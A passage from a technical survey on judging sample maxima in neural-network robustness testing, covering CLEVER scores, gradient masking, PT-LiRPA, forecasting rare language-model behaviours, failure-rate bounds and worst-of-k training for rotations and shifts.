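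1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating a network's slopes, and keep the largest norm.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 batch maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood. In this distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most y is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 above it.
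5. Take the fitted end point a as the estimate of L, and report g(x₀)/a or the radius 5, whichever is smaller.

The parameter c corresponds to the tail exponent α, here for the gradient norm. If any wrong class counts as a failure, the tester repeats the calculation for each of them and reports the smallest score.

The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution, the limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull because it is the only one with an upper end point, and the gradient norm is bounded when g has a finite Lipschitz constant. But a bounded quantity can still have a Gumbel limit if the probability of falling within t of its upper bound shrinks faster than any power of t as t approaches 0.

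They checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed maxima with the fitted distribution. Depending on the network and the target class, between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed at the 5% level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because fitting the parameters to the same 500 values makes the test easier to pass, and a curve that matches the observed maxima can still have the wrong end point.

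Weng and colleagues' Theorem D.1 reveals a further problem with ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, the gradient norm can take only finitely many values, so its distribution has jumps where the Weibull model assumes a smooth tail. Suppose that the example network fails when its output is zero, and that a perturbation's size is the larger of its two input changes. The matching gradient norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, and its largest value is 27 + 14 = 41, on a piece that fills a fifth of the square. Practically every batch of 1,024 draws from the square would contain that value, leaving 500 identical maxima and no spread to fit a Weibull distribution to. Using 41 directly gives a score of 6/41, or 0.146. The smallest change that brings the output to zero is 0.341, so the score is a valid but cautious lower limit. A large network has so many pieces that its gradient norms can look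 continuous, but even then the theoretical case for the Weibull end point is only approximate.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the perturbations found by two attacks on 11 networks. The table gives some of their averages for the Carlini and Wagner attack, a strong gradient search, with perturbations measured by Euclidean length.

| Network | Wrong class | Length found by attack | CLEVER score |
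|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | Random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | Random | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

In most comparisons the average score was below the length found by the attack, as a lower limit should be. In the last two rows it was above, so for some images the attack had succeeded at distances that were safe according to the score. This happened for at most 4% of individual ImageNet images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the differences for Inception-v3 were fairly small.

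They also report that 50 or 100 batches usually gave almost the same score as 500. On their graphics card, a batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so 500 batches took about 74 minutes per image and class. They suggest doubling the number of batches until the score settles, but it can settle at the wrong value.

### The staircase objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER fails in the same way as the attacks it was meant to replace. Gradient masking is any change to a model, deliberate or accidental, that makes its gradients useless to an attacker. His example puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network:

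h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

which rounds each input up to the next of c levels per unit. With c = 255, this hardly affects an ordinary image. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, which random draws have zero probability of hitting, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score.

CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small. For an image with 3,072 inputs, 512,000 draws would probably all miss the ramps if they took up less than about 0.4 billionths of each step.

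Goodfellow added that numerical rounding can have a similar effect. The gradient through a saturated unit, one whose output barely responds to its input, can round to exactly zero, and CLEVER does not detect this. He noted that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its result is not guaranteed to be one.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the network with the staircase in place but computes the gradient as if the staircase returned its input unchanged. The paper also pointed out that CLEVER uses the class scores before the final layer turns them into probabilities, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients.

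Weng and colleagues tested BPDA on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network, using 200 batches of 1,024 draws. For random wrong classes, the average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 when the colour values were cut from eight bits to three, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. The masking no longer raised the score, and they concluded that BPDA resolved Goodfellow's concern.

With BPDA, the score again describes the network behind a known staircase, but it is not a lower limit for the whole system. Suppose that the example network first rounds both inputs up to whole numbers. With BPDA, the score is still 6/41, or 0.146. But raising the first input from 0 to 0.001, less than a hundredth of the supposed limit, makes it round up to 1. The output then falls from 6 to −13, which is a failure.

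Goodfellow had already accepted that users who know about the masking and remove it might get reasonable estimates. The reply doesn't help users who haven't noticed the masking. CLEVER had also given scores larger than the perturbations in successful attacks when there was no staircase, so it only estimates a lower limit, with no proof that the estimate isn't too high.

The same reply introduced a second-order score for twice-differentiable networks. If g(x₀) is the margin, B the gradient norm at the image and A the largest curvature in the ball, the margin after a perturbation of length r is at least g(x₀) − Br − Ar²/2. The score is the r at which this bound reaches zero, or R if that is smaller. Computing B takes only one evaluation, but A is a maximum, so CLEVER again estimates it by sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the first-order one for 82% of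 images when the wrong class was the runner-up, but for only 24% when it was chosen at random.

### PT-LiRPA: adding a correction to every unit

Marzari and colleagues use de Haan's limit in their verifier, PT-LiRPA. The Lipschitz bound in their Theorem 3.5 becomes too loose when there are many inputs, so in Theorem 3.7 they extend the sampled range of each hidden unit at both ends by de Haan's correction. The theorem states that the extended range contains every value the unit can take with probability at least 1 − 2q, and that this holds for m units together with probability at least 1 − 2mq.

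In the example network, using the extended ranges narrows CROWN's output range from [−42, 24.3] to [−34.91, 24.3]. The bound on the deviation falls from 48 to 40.9, close to the true maximum of 39. Applying the correction directly to the sampled outputs gives [−34.02, 18.83], whose upper end is slightly below the true highest output of about 18.86. Marzari and colleagues mention this miss as a reason to combine sampling with a verifier.

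The theorem assumes that the gap converges to a Weibull distribution after suitable rescaling. According to the paper, this holds for uniformly differentiable networks, and ReLU networks can be split into cases in which every unit is fixed as on or off. However, the number of cases can double with each unit. The network is also linear within each case, so linear programming finds the exact range without sampling.

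A sample cannot confirm the assumption for values beyond its own maximum. But for units in the first hidden layer, the true maximum can be calculated directly and compared with the estimate, because these units depend linearly on the inputs. If a unit's weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image all have the same size, its largest movement among 350,000 draws is typically 9.5% of its true maximum. The correction as printed, with q = 0.01, raises this to about a fifth of the true maximum, so a range that is meant to be complete leaves out most of the unit's possible movement.

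One reason is an apparent error in the formula, which Marzari and colleagues print with the exponent −α where the derivation above gives −1/α. With the printed exponent and a known α, the true confidence is (1 − q)^(α²), so a nominal 99% becomes 96% when α is 2 and 37% when α is 10.

The number of units causes a second problem. With q = 0.01, the average correction on six MNIST networks was 8.3% of the smallest sampled value at 350,000 draws. The paper describes this as 99% confidence in the final results, but the 99% applies to only one end of one unit's range. For both ends of the range to be correct for all 1,024 units together with 99% confidence, q must be about five in a million, and the correction formula as printed then gives a value roughly 2,000 times as large. A correction of that size is hard to reconcile with the tight bounds reported at a joint confidence of 99%.

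Marzari and colleagues then added the method to α,β-CROWN, a leading exact verifier, and tested the combination on problems from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition.

| Benchmark | Problems | Undecided without PT-LiRPA | Undecided with it | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
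| CIFAR-10, uneven brightness | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA's totals of safe and unsafe answers match the exact verifier's on the two benchmarks that the exact verifier fully solved. PT-LiRPA also declared all eight previously undecided problems safe, but the experiment cannot show whether those verdicts are right because the exact verifier had no answer for them. In another test, on one MNIST image, PT-LiRPA's bounds for all ten outputs contained the exact ranges. This can happen even when some unit ranges are too narrow, because the final step still covers the whole input region and adds its own slack.

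### Forecasting the largest of a larger sample

A developer may not need the true maximum. If a language model will receive 100,000 queries after release, it may be enough to know how bad the worst of those is likely to be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this from a few hundred test queries.

The method starts with the elicitation probability P of each query, the chance that the model's answer to it shows an unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny but not zero, so a query can carry a measurable risk even if every answer seen so far was harmless.

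1. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each of them.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

The straight line corresponds to a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues justify it by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, and say that future work could test how well the other extreme-value families fit for each forecast. The line means that −ln P for the worst query falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If −ln P is 10 for the worst of 100 queries and 8 for the worst of 1,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is 5.12. The probability therefore rises from 0.005% at 100 queries to 0.6% at 100,000.

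For one set of tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 powers of ten for forecasts of 10,000 queries, and from 1.3 to 1.2 for forecasts of 90,000.

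The method's estimate was too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method's was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they falsely reassure a developer.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated the elicitation probabilities by sampling many complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The researchers also used the method to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for generating attack queries. It picked the better option in 63% of cases, and in 79% of those where the two differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the more common winner would have been right in 54% of cases.

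Jones and colleagues list several limits of their method. A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance, and the test set may be too small to show the tail. The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers adapt. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

Even so, forecasting a larger sample is easier than estimating M, because the line only has to hold from a share of 1/m, for m test queries, down to 1/n. An estimate of M needs the shape of the tail all the way down to a share of zero. For the linear effect over a ball with 3,072 inputs, a straight-line fit of this kind, applied directly to the ten largest deviations among 2,000 draws, typically predicts that the largest of a million will be just under 10% of M. The actual figure is 8.7%, so the forecast is useful,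 although the same ten values give almost no information about the size of M.

### Peaks that no draw has touched

Every method above uses only the sampled values, so two systems that produce the same sample get the same estimate. In the earlier example with a broad peak of height 10 and a narrow one of height 30, 10,000 draws miss the narrow peak 82% of the time, and any estimator then gives the same result as if that peak did not exist. A goodness-of-fit test cannot detect the missed peak either, because it uses the same data.

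The same narrow peak matters for a forecast only if the larger sample is likely to include a draw from it. A forecast of about 10 would usually be close for 10,000 draws, but it would almost certainly be too low for a million, because about nine of them would land high enough on the peak to exceed 10.

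## Checking a sample maximum and deciding whether it is good enough

Whether a sample maximum is good enough depends on what the tester needs to know: whether any permitted perturbation makes the system fail, how common such perturbations are, or how bad the worst one is. The same random sample provides evidence on all three questions, but stronger evidence on some than on others.

Suppose the specification lets the output of the example network move by at most 30, and a tester makes 1,000 uniform draws. The output moves by more than 30 in about 3.7% of the square, so at least one draw is practically certain to break the limit, which proves that the network can fail. In about 95% of runs, the share of failing draws will be within 1.2 percentage points of the true 3.7%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The sample maximum will typically be 37.8, but this proves only that M is at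 least 37.8, and the draws alone cannot rule out an M of 390.

If no draw fails, the tester knows that failures are probably rare, but not whether any exist.

### Frequency as the target

Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that leave the system's answer correct. Adversarial robustness counts an input as robust only if no permitted perturbation changes the answer. The two can differ widely. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and let every colour value change by up to 8/255 of its range. The classifier was right on 99.30% of uniform random perturbations, but a gradient search found a harmful perturbation for all but 6.33% of the images. Both figures exclude images that the classifier got wrong before any perturbation.

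Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that how often a model fails is a better target than whether it can fail at all. Nobody can compute adversarial robustness directly, since even a small greyscale image has more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. A search can miss failures, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of robust inputs. Proofs give a lower limit, which is usually far below the upper one. A tester can, however, estimate a failure rate without bias from a finite sample.

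Mu and Lim also object that adversarial robustness ignores how many harmful perturbations there are. A network may have no harmful perturbations around half of its inputs and many around the other half, and users experience the overall rate. Marzari and colleagues similarly object that exact verifiers reject a region whether it contains a single harmful input or a large unsafe area.

The main weakness of a failure rate is that it depends on the distribution of perturbations. In the example network, 3.7% of uniform draws from the square move the output by more than 30, compared with 13.4% of draws along the edge. M is 39 in both cases. Wang and colleagues point out that a tester rarely knows the real distribution. The Gaussian and uniform distributions in the literature are only illustrations.

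They propose to report the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of distributions, and they prove that this value lies between adversarial robustness and the probabilistic robustness for any single distribution in the set. If the set is unrestricted, the value equals adversarial robustness, because a distribution can put all its weight on one harmful perturbation. For the classifier above, the estimates ranged from 86.5% to 95.0%, depending on whether the distribution could vary with the image, its label or both.

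These estimates come from an optimiser that may miss the lowest value, so, like a sample maximum, they tend to be too reassuring. For example, with a limit of 16/255, the estimate was 73.25% when the distribution had to be the same for every image and 84.17% when it could vary with the image. A distribution that can vary can also stay the same, so the true minimum in the second case cannot be above 73.25%. The second estimate was therefore at least 10.9 points too high.

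A failure rate also doesn't measure how large the failures are. Even a low rate can mean many failures, since a system that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about ten times a day if it is used a million times daily. The failure rate is the right thing to estimate when perturbations arise by chance, the tester has evidence of their distribution, and users can tolerate an occasional failure. The tester needs the worst case when somebody may choose the perturbation deliberately or when one failure is too many.

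### Putting a limit on the failure rate

A tester who chooses frequency should report an upper limit as well as the observed share of failures. Mu and Lim recommend an exact binomial test. If k of n draws fail, and the tester wants to show that at most a share κ of perturbations fail, the test computes the probability of k or fewer failures when the true share is exactly κ:

Σ C(n, i) κ^i (1 − κ)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k.

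If the result is 5% or less, the tester can make the claim with 95% confidence. For κ = 1%, this takes 299 draws with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The tester must fix the number of draws, n, in advance, since adding draws until the test passes would weaken the guarantee.

Mu and Lim criticise earlier work by Robey and colleagues for relying on the raw share of failures among 100 draws. Even if none of the 100 draws fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3%.

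Mu and Lim's numerical example needs correcting. With 2 failures in 30 draws and κ = 1%, the formula gives 0.997, so the draws don't support a claim that at most 1% of perturbations fail. An approximate method, the Agresti–Coull interval, gives a lower limit of 1.53% for the failure share. Mu and Lim take this to mean that the approximation wrongly accepts the claim, but a lower limit above 1% is evidence against the claim. The exact method also gives evidence against it, because two or more failures in 30 draws would occur only 3.6% of the time if 1% of perturbations failed.

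Testers need another approach for very rare failures, because they could make a million draws and see none. Webb and colleagues (2019), whom Wang and colleagues credit with the first formal definition of probabilistic robustness, estimated small failure rates by multi-level splitting. This method breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For a failure rate of one in a million, the tester might set six rising levels of deviation, so that a tenth of all perturbations exceed the first level and a tenth of those above each level exceed the next. The tester estimates each fraction separately and multiplies them. The method needs a continuous measure of deviation to define the levels, and it can miss a narrow peak if the perturbations that pass the intermediate levels are not near it.

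### Ten random draws against a gradient search

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of searching for the worst case. A perturbation could rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size horizontally and vertically, so it had only three parameters.

The gradient search started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps in the direction that raised the classifier's loss. The second method, worst-of-10, drew ten random transformations and kept the one on which the classifier did worst. The third, a grid search, tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers with ordinary training. A lower accuracy means the method found more failures.

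| Images | Unperturbed | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random draws found more failures than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search found slightly fewer failures than a single random draw, and on ImageNet it found slightly more.

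Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs a peak near its starting point and stops there. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. Random draws do not get stuck because each one lands in a new place, and with only three parameters, a few draws cover quite different transformations. When every pixel can change separately, there are thousands of parameters and gradient search is far stronger, as Wang and colleagues' results show.

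One ImageNet classifier, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, was slightly more accurate under the gradient search (66.05%) than on unperturbed images (65.96%). This can happen only if the search leaves out the unperturbed image. A tester should keep the worst result across all inputs tried, including the unperturbed one.

Although worst-of-10 beat the gradient search, it missed many of the failures that the grid found. At least 86% of the CIFAR-10 images that survived ten random draws failed somewhere on the grid, because images differ greatly in how many transformations cause errors. On average, 39% of random draws gave a wrong answer. If every image had that same error rate, accuracy under worst-of-10 would be 0.7%, not 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues report that most images had only a few harmful grid points, while a significant fraction failed on 20% or more of the grid. Ten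 draws all miss an image's failures 11% of the time if a fifth of its transformations are harmful, but 90% of the time if only one in a hundred is.

The harmful angles fell in separate ranges, so a model could classify an image correctly at 10° and 20° but misclassify it at 15°. Testers also had to vary rotations and shifts together, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.2% on a grid of shifts alone and 24.7% on a grid of rotations alone, but 2.8% when both could vary.

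With so few parameters, searching the whole grid also takes fewer trials than random sampling to find rare failures. If only one of the 775 grid points is harmful, a tester who picks points at random needs about 2,320 draws to find it with 95% probability, while trying every point takes 775.

Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, which might make some failures unavoidable. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view. The accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, retrained on such images, still fell from 91.8% to 25.5% under worst-of-10 and to 6.6% on the grid, so lost content explains few of the failures.

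### How much a finer grid adds

A grid can also miss the worst case. On CIFAR-10, neighbouring grid points are 2° and 1.5 pixels apart, and harmful transformations can lie between them. The accuracy on the grid is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tested this on three training methods designed to improve robustness to rotations and shifts, using a grid of 7,500 points (ten shifts in each direction and 75 angles). On CIFAR-10, the finer grid lowered the methods' accuracy from 68.1% to 65.7%, from 70.4% to 68.3% and from 75.9% to 74.6%. It did not change their ranking on CIFAR-10 or on the two other image sets tested.

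Almost ten times as many evaluations lowered accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.5 points, which suggests that the coarser grid was already close to the worst case for these networks. Yang and colleagues did not report the finer grid for a network with ordinary training. This hardly matters for the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy of 2.8% could fall by at most another 2.8 points. The ImageNet figure of 31.4% is less certain, because neighbouring shifts on that grid are 12 pixels apart and the experiments did not include a finer one.

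### When a weak search picks the wrong system

A weak search can underestimate the worst-case effect more for one system than for another, so it can misidentify which is more robust. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against small, deliberately harmful changes to pixels. The ordinary classifier was slightly more accurate than this one under worst-of-10, at 20.1% against 19.4%, but less accurate on the grid, at 2.8% against 6.0%.

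The lead under worst-of-10 is only 0.75 points, which could be due to chance even with 10,000 test images. The 3.2-point difference on the grid is much too large to be due to chance. So the ten draws could not reliably distinguish the classifiers, and a tester who relied on the small lead would have picked the one that did worse on the grid.

Gradient search produced a clearer reversal on MNIST. The adversarially trained classifier had 81.2% accuracy under gradient search, against 79.8% for the ordinary one, but on the grid it had only 1.2%, against 26.0%. Yang and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 training methods that had used gradient search over rotations and shifts. The method with the best grid accuracy, 77.7%, had the lowest accuracy under gradient search, 88.2%. The other two reached 88.8% and 89.9% under gradient search but only 64.3% and 69.7% on the grid. Mu and Lim warn more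 generally that the result of an attack depends on the attack as well as the model, especially if the model was trained against that attack.

Random sampling with few draws per input can reverse the worst-case ranking of two systems, because the result also depends on how often each system fails. Suppose system A fails on 1% of the perturbations of every input, while system B fails on half of the perturbations of one input in five and on none for the rest. With ten draws per input, A passes on 90% of inputs and B on 80%. With 1,000 draws, A passes on almost none and B still passes on 80%. The overall failure rate is 1% for A and 10% for B, so A is better if the perturbations are random, and B is better if an attacker chooses them. A few draws per input give a result between the overall failure rate and the worst case.

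### Four checks on a single result

The simplest check is to repeat the run with fresh draws. If one run gives a much lower sample maximum than the other, it falls short of M by at least the difference. Close agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs can fall short of M by similar amounts. Under the power law p(t) ≈ c·t^α, two runs of equal size differ on average by 2(1 − 2^(−1/α)) times the average gap. This is 100% of the average gap for α = 1, 59% for α = 2 and 13% for α = 10. For the example network, two runs of 1,000 draws differ by about 0.8 on average, while the average gap is 1.3.

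The next step is to start a gradient search from the best draw. In the example network, every point with a deviation above 24 lies on the slope that leads up to the worst case. These points fill 10% of the square, so 28 draws include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A gradient search from the best draw then reaches 39 if its steps are small enough. Random sampling alone needs about 43,700 draws to come within 1% of M with the same probability.

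Starting the search from several of the best draws is safer than starting from only the best one, which may lie on a lower peak. In the earlier example with a broad peak of height 10 and a narrow one of height 30, a search from the best of 10,000 draws usually climbs the broad peak and stops at 10. The search also needs enough steps. With a limit of 16/255 per colour value, Wang and colleagues found that 3.1% of CIFAR-10 images survived a three-step gradient search, 0.05% survived a longer one and none survived AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. If there are only two or three parameters, adding a grid also helps, as the rotation tests show.

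The tester can also plant a known worst case and check whether the procedure finds it. For example, the tester could place a disc of radius 0.1 at random inside the example network's square and set the deviation there to 100. The disc fills about 0.2% of the square, so a set of 1,000 uniform draws should have an 86% chance of hitting it at least once. If the tester runs the test 20 times, moving the disc each time, the draws should hit it in about 17 runs. If they hit it in only eight, the sampler is probably faulty. It may, for instance, be drawing the radius of a ball incorrectly or never reaching the edge of the region.

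For pure random sampling, the formula already gives the chance of success, so planting a peak mainly tests the code. Planting is more informative for a gradient search, which has no such formula, but the planted peak must be about as narrow and as hard to climb as the failures the tester is worried about. When there are many inputs, the tester can simply replace the system with a linear function, whose maximum M is easy to calculate. With 3,072 inputs and a ball as the region, the largest value in 2,000 draws would be only about 6% of M.

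To show that M is below a given limit, the tester needs a certified upper bound, which none of these checks provides. In the example network, 10,000 draws typically give a sample maximum of about 38.6, and the CROWN verifier proves that no deviation exceeds 48. M therefore lies between 38.6 and 48, and the sample maximum is at least 80% of M. The network passes if the specification allows a deviation of 50 and fails if it allows only 35. If it allows 40, the tester cannot yet decide.

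If the limit is 40, more draws would not help, because the true maximum is 39 and no draw can exceed it. The tester needs a tighter upper bound. PT-LiRPA's figure of 40.9 is above the limit, and it is not a certified bound because it relies on a sample.

Many verifiers tighten their bounds by branch and bound, as Marzari and colleagues describe. The verifier divides the region into smaller parts, or splits the problem into cases with a particular ReLU on or off, and bounds each part or case separately. It stops when all of them meet the specification or when it finds a violation. The example network has four ReLUs, so there are at most 16 on/off cases, and together they give an M of exactly 39. Large networks often have too many cases to compute M exactly this way.

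### Scores over sampled prompt wordings

A language model's performance can depend substantially on a prompt's wording, as *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* found, so testers often try several wordings and report the range of scores. Suppose a tester draws 20 wordings at random from a large collection, tests each on the same 500 questions, and gets scores from 62% to 71%.

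If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, these scores are exact for those 500 questions. The worst wording in the collection then scores 62% or less and the best scores 71% or more, so the full range is at least nine points, but the sample puts no upper limit on it. By the coverage formula, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the wordings score 62% or more, or that at least 78% score between 62% and 71%. Both claims apply only to the collection the tester sampled from, and users may write prompts quite unlike anything in it.

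The range is less reliable as an estimate for other questions of the same kind. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If all 20 wordings were equally good and their errors were independent, the gap between the lowest and highest scores would still average about 7.9 points. Every wording uses the same questions, so the errors are not fully independent, and chance probably accounts for less than that. The tester can rerun the best and worst wordings on new questions to find out how much of the nine-point range is real.

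The range also does not show how often a user could make the model fail by rewording a particular question. Suppose the model fails each question under two of the 20 wordings, and the failures are spread evenly across the wordings. Every wording then scores 90% and the range is zero, although every question has a wording that makes the model fail. To measure how often such a wording exists, the tester must find the worst wording for each question separately, as Engstrom and colleagues did for each image.

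### Deciding and reporting

The table sets out when the evidence is enough for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Is sampling enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail | One failure that the tester can reproduce | Yes |
| Failures are rare | An upper limit on the failure rate, from draws that match the conditions of use | Yes |
| The deviation never exceeds a limit | A certified upper bound below that limit | No |
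| The worst case is about this large | A sample maximum close to a certified upper bound | Only together with the bound |
| System A has a smaller worst case than system B | A certified upper bound for A below the sample maximum for B | Only for B |

A report of a sample maximum should give the region, the way of drawing, the number of draws and the perturbation that produced the largest deviation, so that others can check it. For the example network, it could read:

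The largest change in output among 10,000 independent uniform draws from the square [−2, 2] × [−1, 3] was 38.6, at the input (1.98, 1.47). The true maximum over the square is therefore at least 38.6, and CROWN gives a proven upper bound of 48. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of the inputs in the square, measured by area, produce a change larger than 38.6.

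## Training on the worst of k random draws

A developer who finds a large deviation usually wants to remove it, and random draws can help with that too. Data augmentation perturbs each training example once at random and trains the model on the result. Worst-of-k training perturbs the example k times and trains only on the version that the model handles worst:

```
for x, y in training_data:
    candidates = [perturb(x) for _ in range(k)]
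    worst = max(candidates, key=lambda z: loss(model(z), y))
    update(model, worst, y)
```

Here the loss replaces the deviation. The function `perturb` applies a uniform draw from the perturbation region, and `update` takes one gradient step to lower the loss on the chosen version.

With k = 10, each update needs ten forward passes, which compute the model's outputs, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each, so if both kinds of pass take the same time, each update takes 5.5 times as long. Engstrom and colleagues put the increase in training time at roughly a factor of six. Training that searched their full grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift at every update would take almost 400 times as long as ordinary training.

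### What the loop minimises

Worst-of-k training uses the expected largest loss among k random draws as its objective, not the worst-case loss. When a single draw has the highest loss, the gradient of the largest of the k losses is the gradient at that draw. Each update therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the expected largest loss.

To see how this differs from the worst case, rank all the perturbations of one example by their loss. Let Q(u) be the loss at quantile u, so that a share u of the region has a loss of at most Q(u). All k draws fall at or below quantile u with probability u^k. The quantile of the largest loss therefore has density k·u^(k−1), and

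E[largest of k losses] = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · k·u^(k−1) du.

The expected loss of the worst of k draws is an average over the whole region, with more weight on perturbations with higher losses. For k = 1 the weights are equal, which gives data augmentation. For k = 10 the chosen draw is on average at about the 91st percentile of the loss (10/11). The worst tenth of the region gets 65% of the weight, and the half with the lowest losses gets 0.1%. As k grows, the objective approaches the essential maximum of the loss.

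For example, suppose model A has a loss of 1 under every perturbation, while model B has a loss of 5 on 1% of the region and zero elsewhere. B has a lower average loss than A (0.05 against 1) and a lower worst-of-10 objective (0.48 against 1), but a higher worst-case loss (5 against 1). If B's loss were 5 on 5% of the region, its worst-of-10 objective would be 2.0, and worst-of-10 training would select A. At 1%, k would have to be at least 23 for A to have the lower objective.

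### What ten draws can find

If a share q of the region is harmful, k draws include at least one harmful perturbation with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. A single update can easily miss a rare failure, but training makes new draws each time it returns to an example. Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 updates of 64 images each. That is about 102 passes over the 50,000 training images, so worst-of-10 training makes about 1,020 draws per image. The table gives the probability of drawing at least one harmful perturbation if q stays the same throughout training.

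| Harmful share of the region | One draw | Ten draws | Ten draws in each of 102 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Repeated passes also help because the model uses the same weights for all the images. If it fails on many images at similar angles, an update on one of them can also correct the others. Even when the model fails on none of the ten draws, training on the one with the highest loss can still move it further from a failure.

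Training on a failure once does not guarantee its removal, however. Later updates can undo the repair or create a new failure elsewhere. Progress also slows as failures become rarer. Once the harmful share of an image's region has fallen to 1%, only about one update in ten on that image includes a failure.

Repeated passes help little when the harmful share of the region is extremely small, as it can be in high dimensions. If the region is a 3,072-dimensional ball and the decision boundary is flat and lies a tenth of the radius from the center, about one random draw in 73 million crosses the boundary. The 102 passes amount to about 51 million draws over all the images, so if every image were in that position, training would include less than one harmful draw on average.

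### Results for rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues trained some classifiers with one random rotation and shift per image and others with the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, then tested them all on the grid.

| Images | Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy on one random draw | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
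| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

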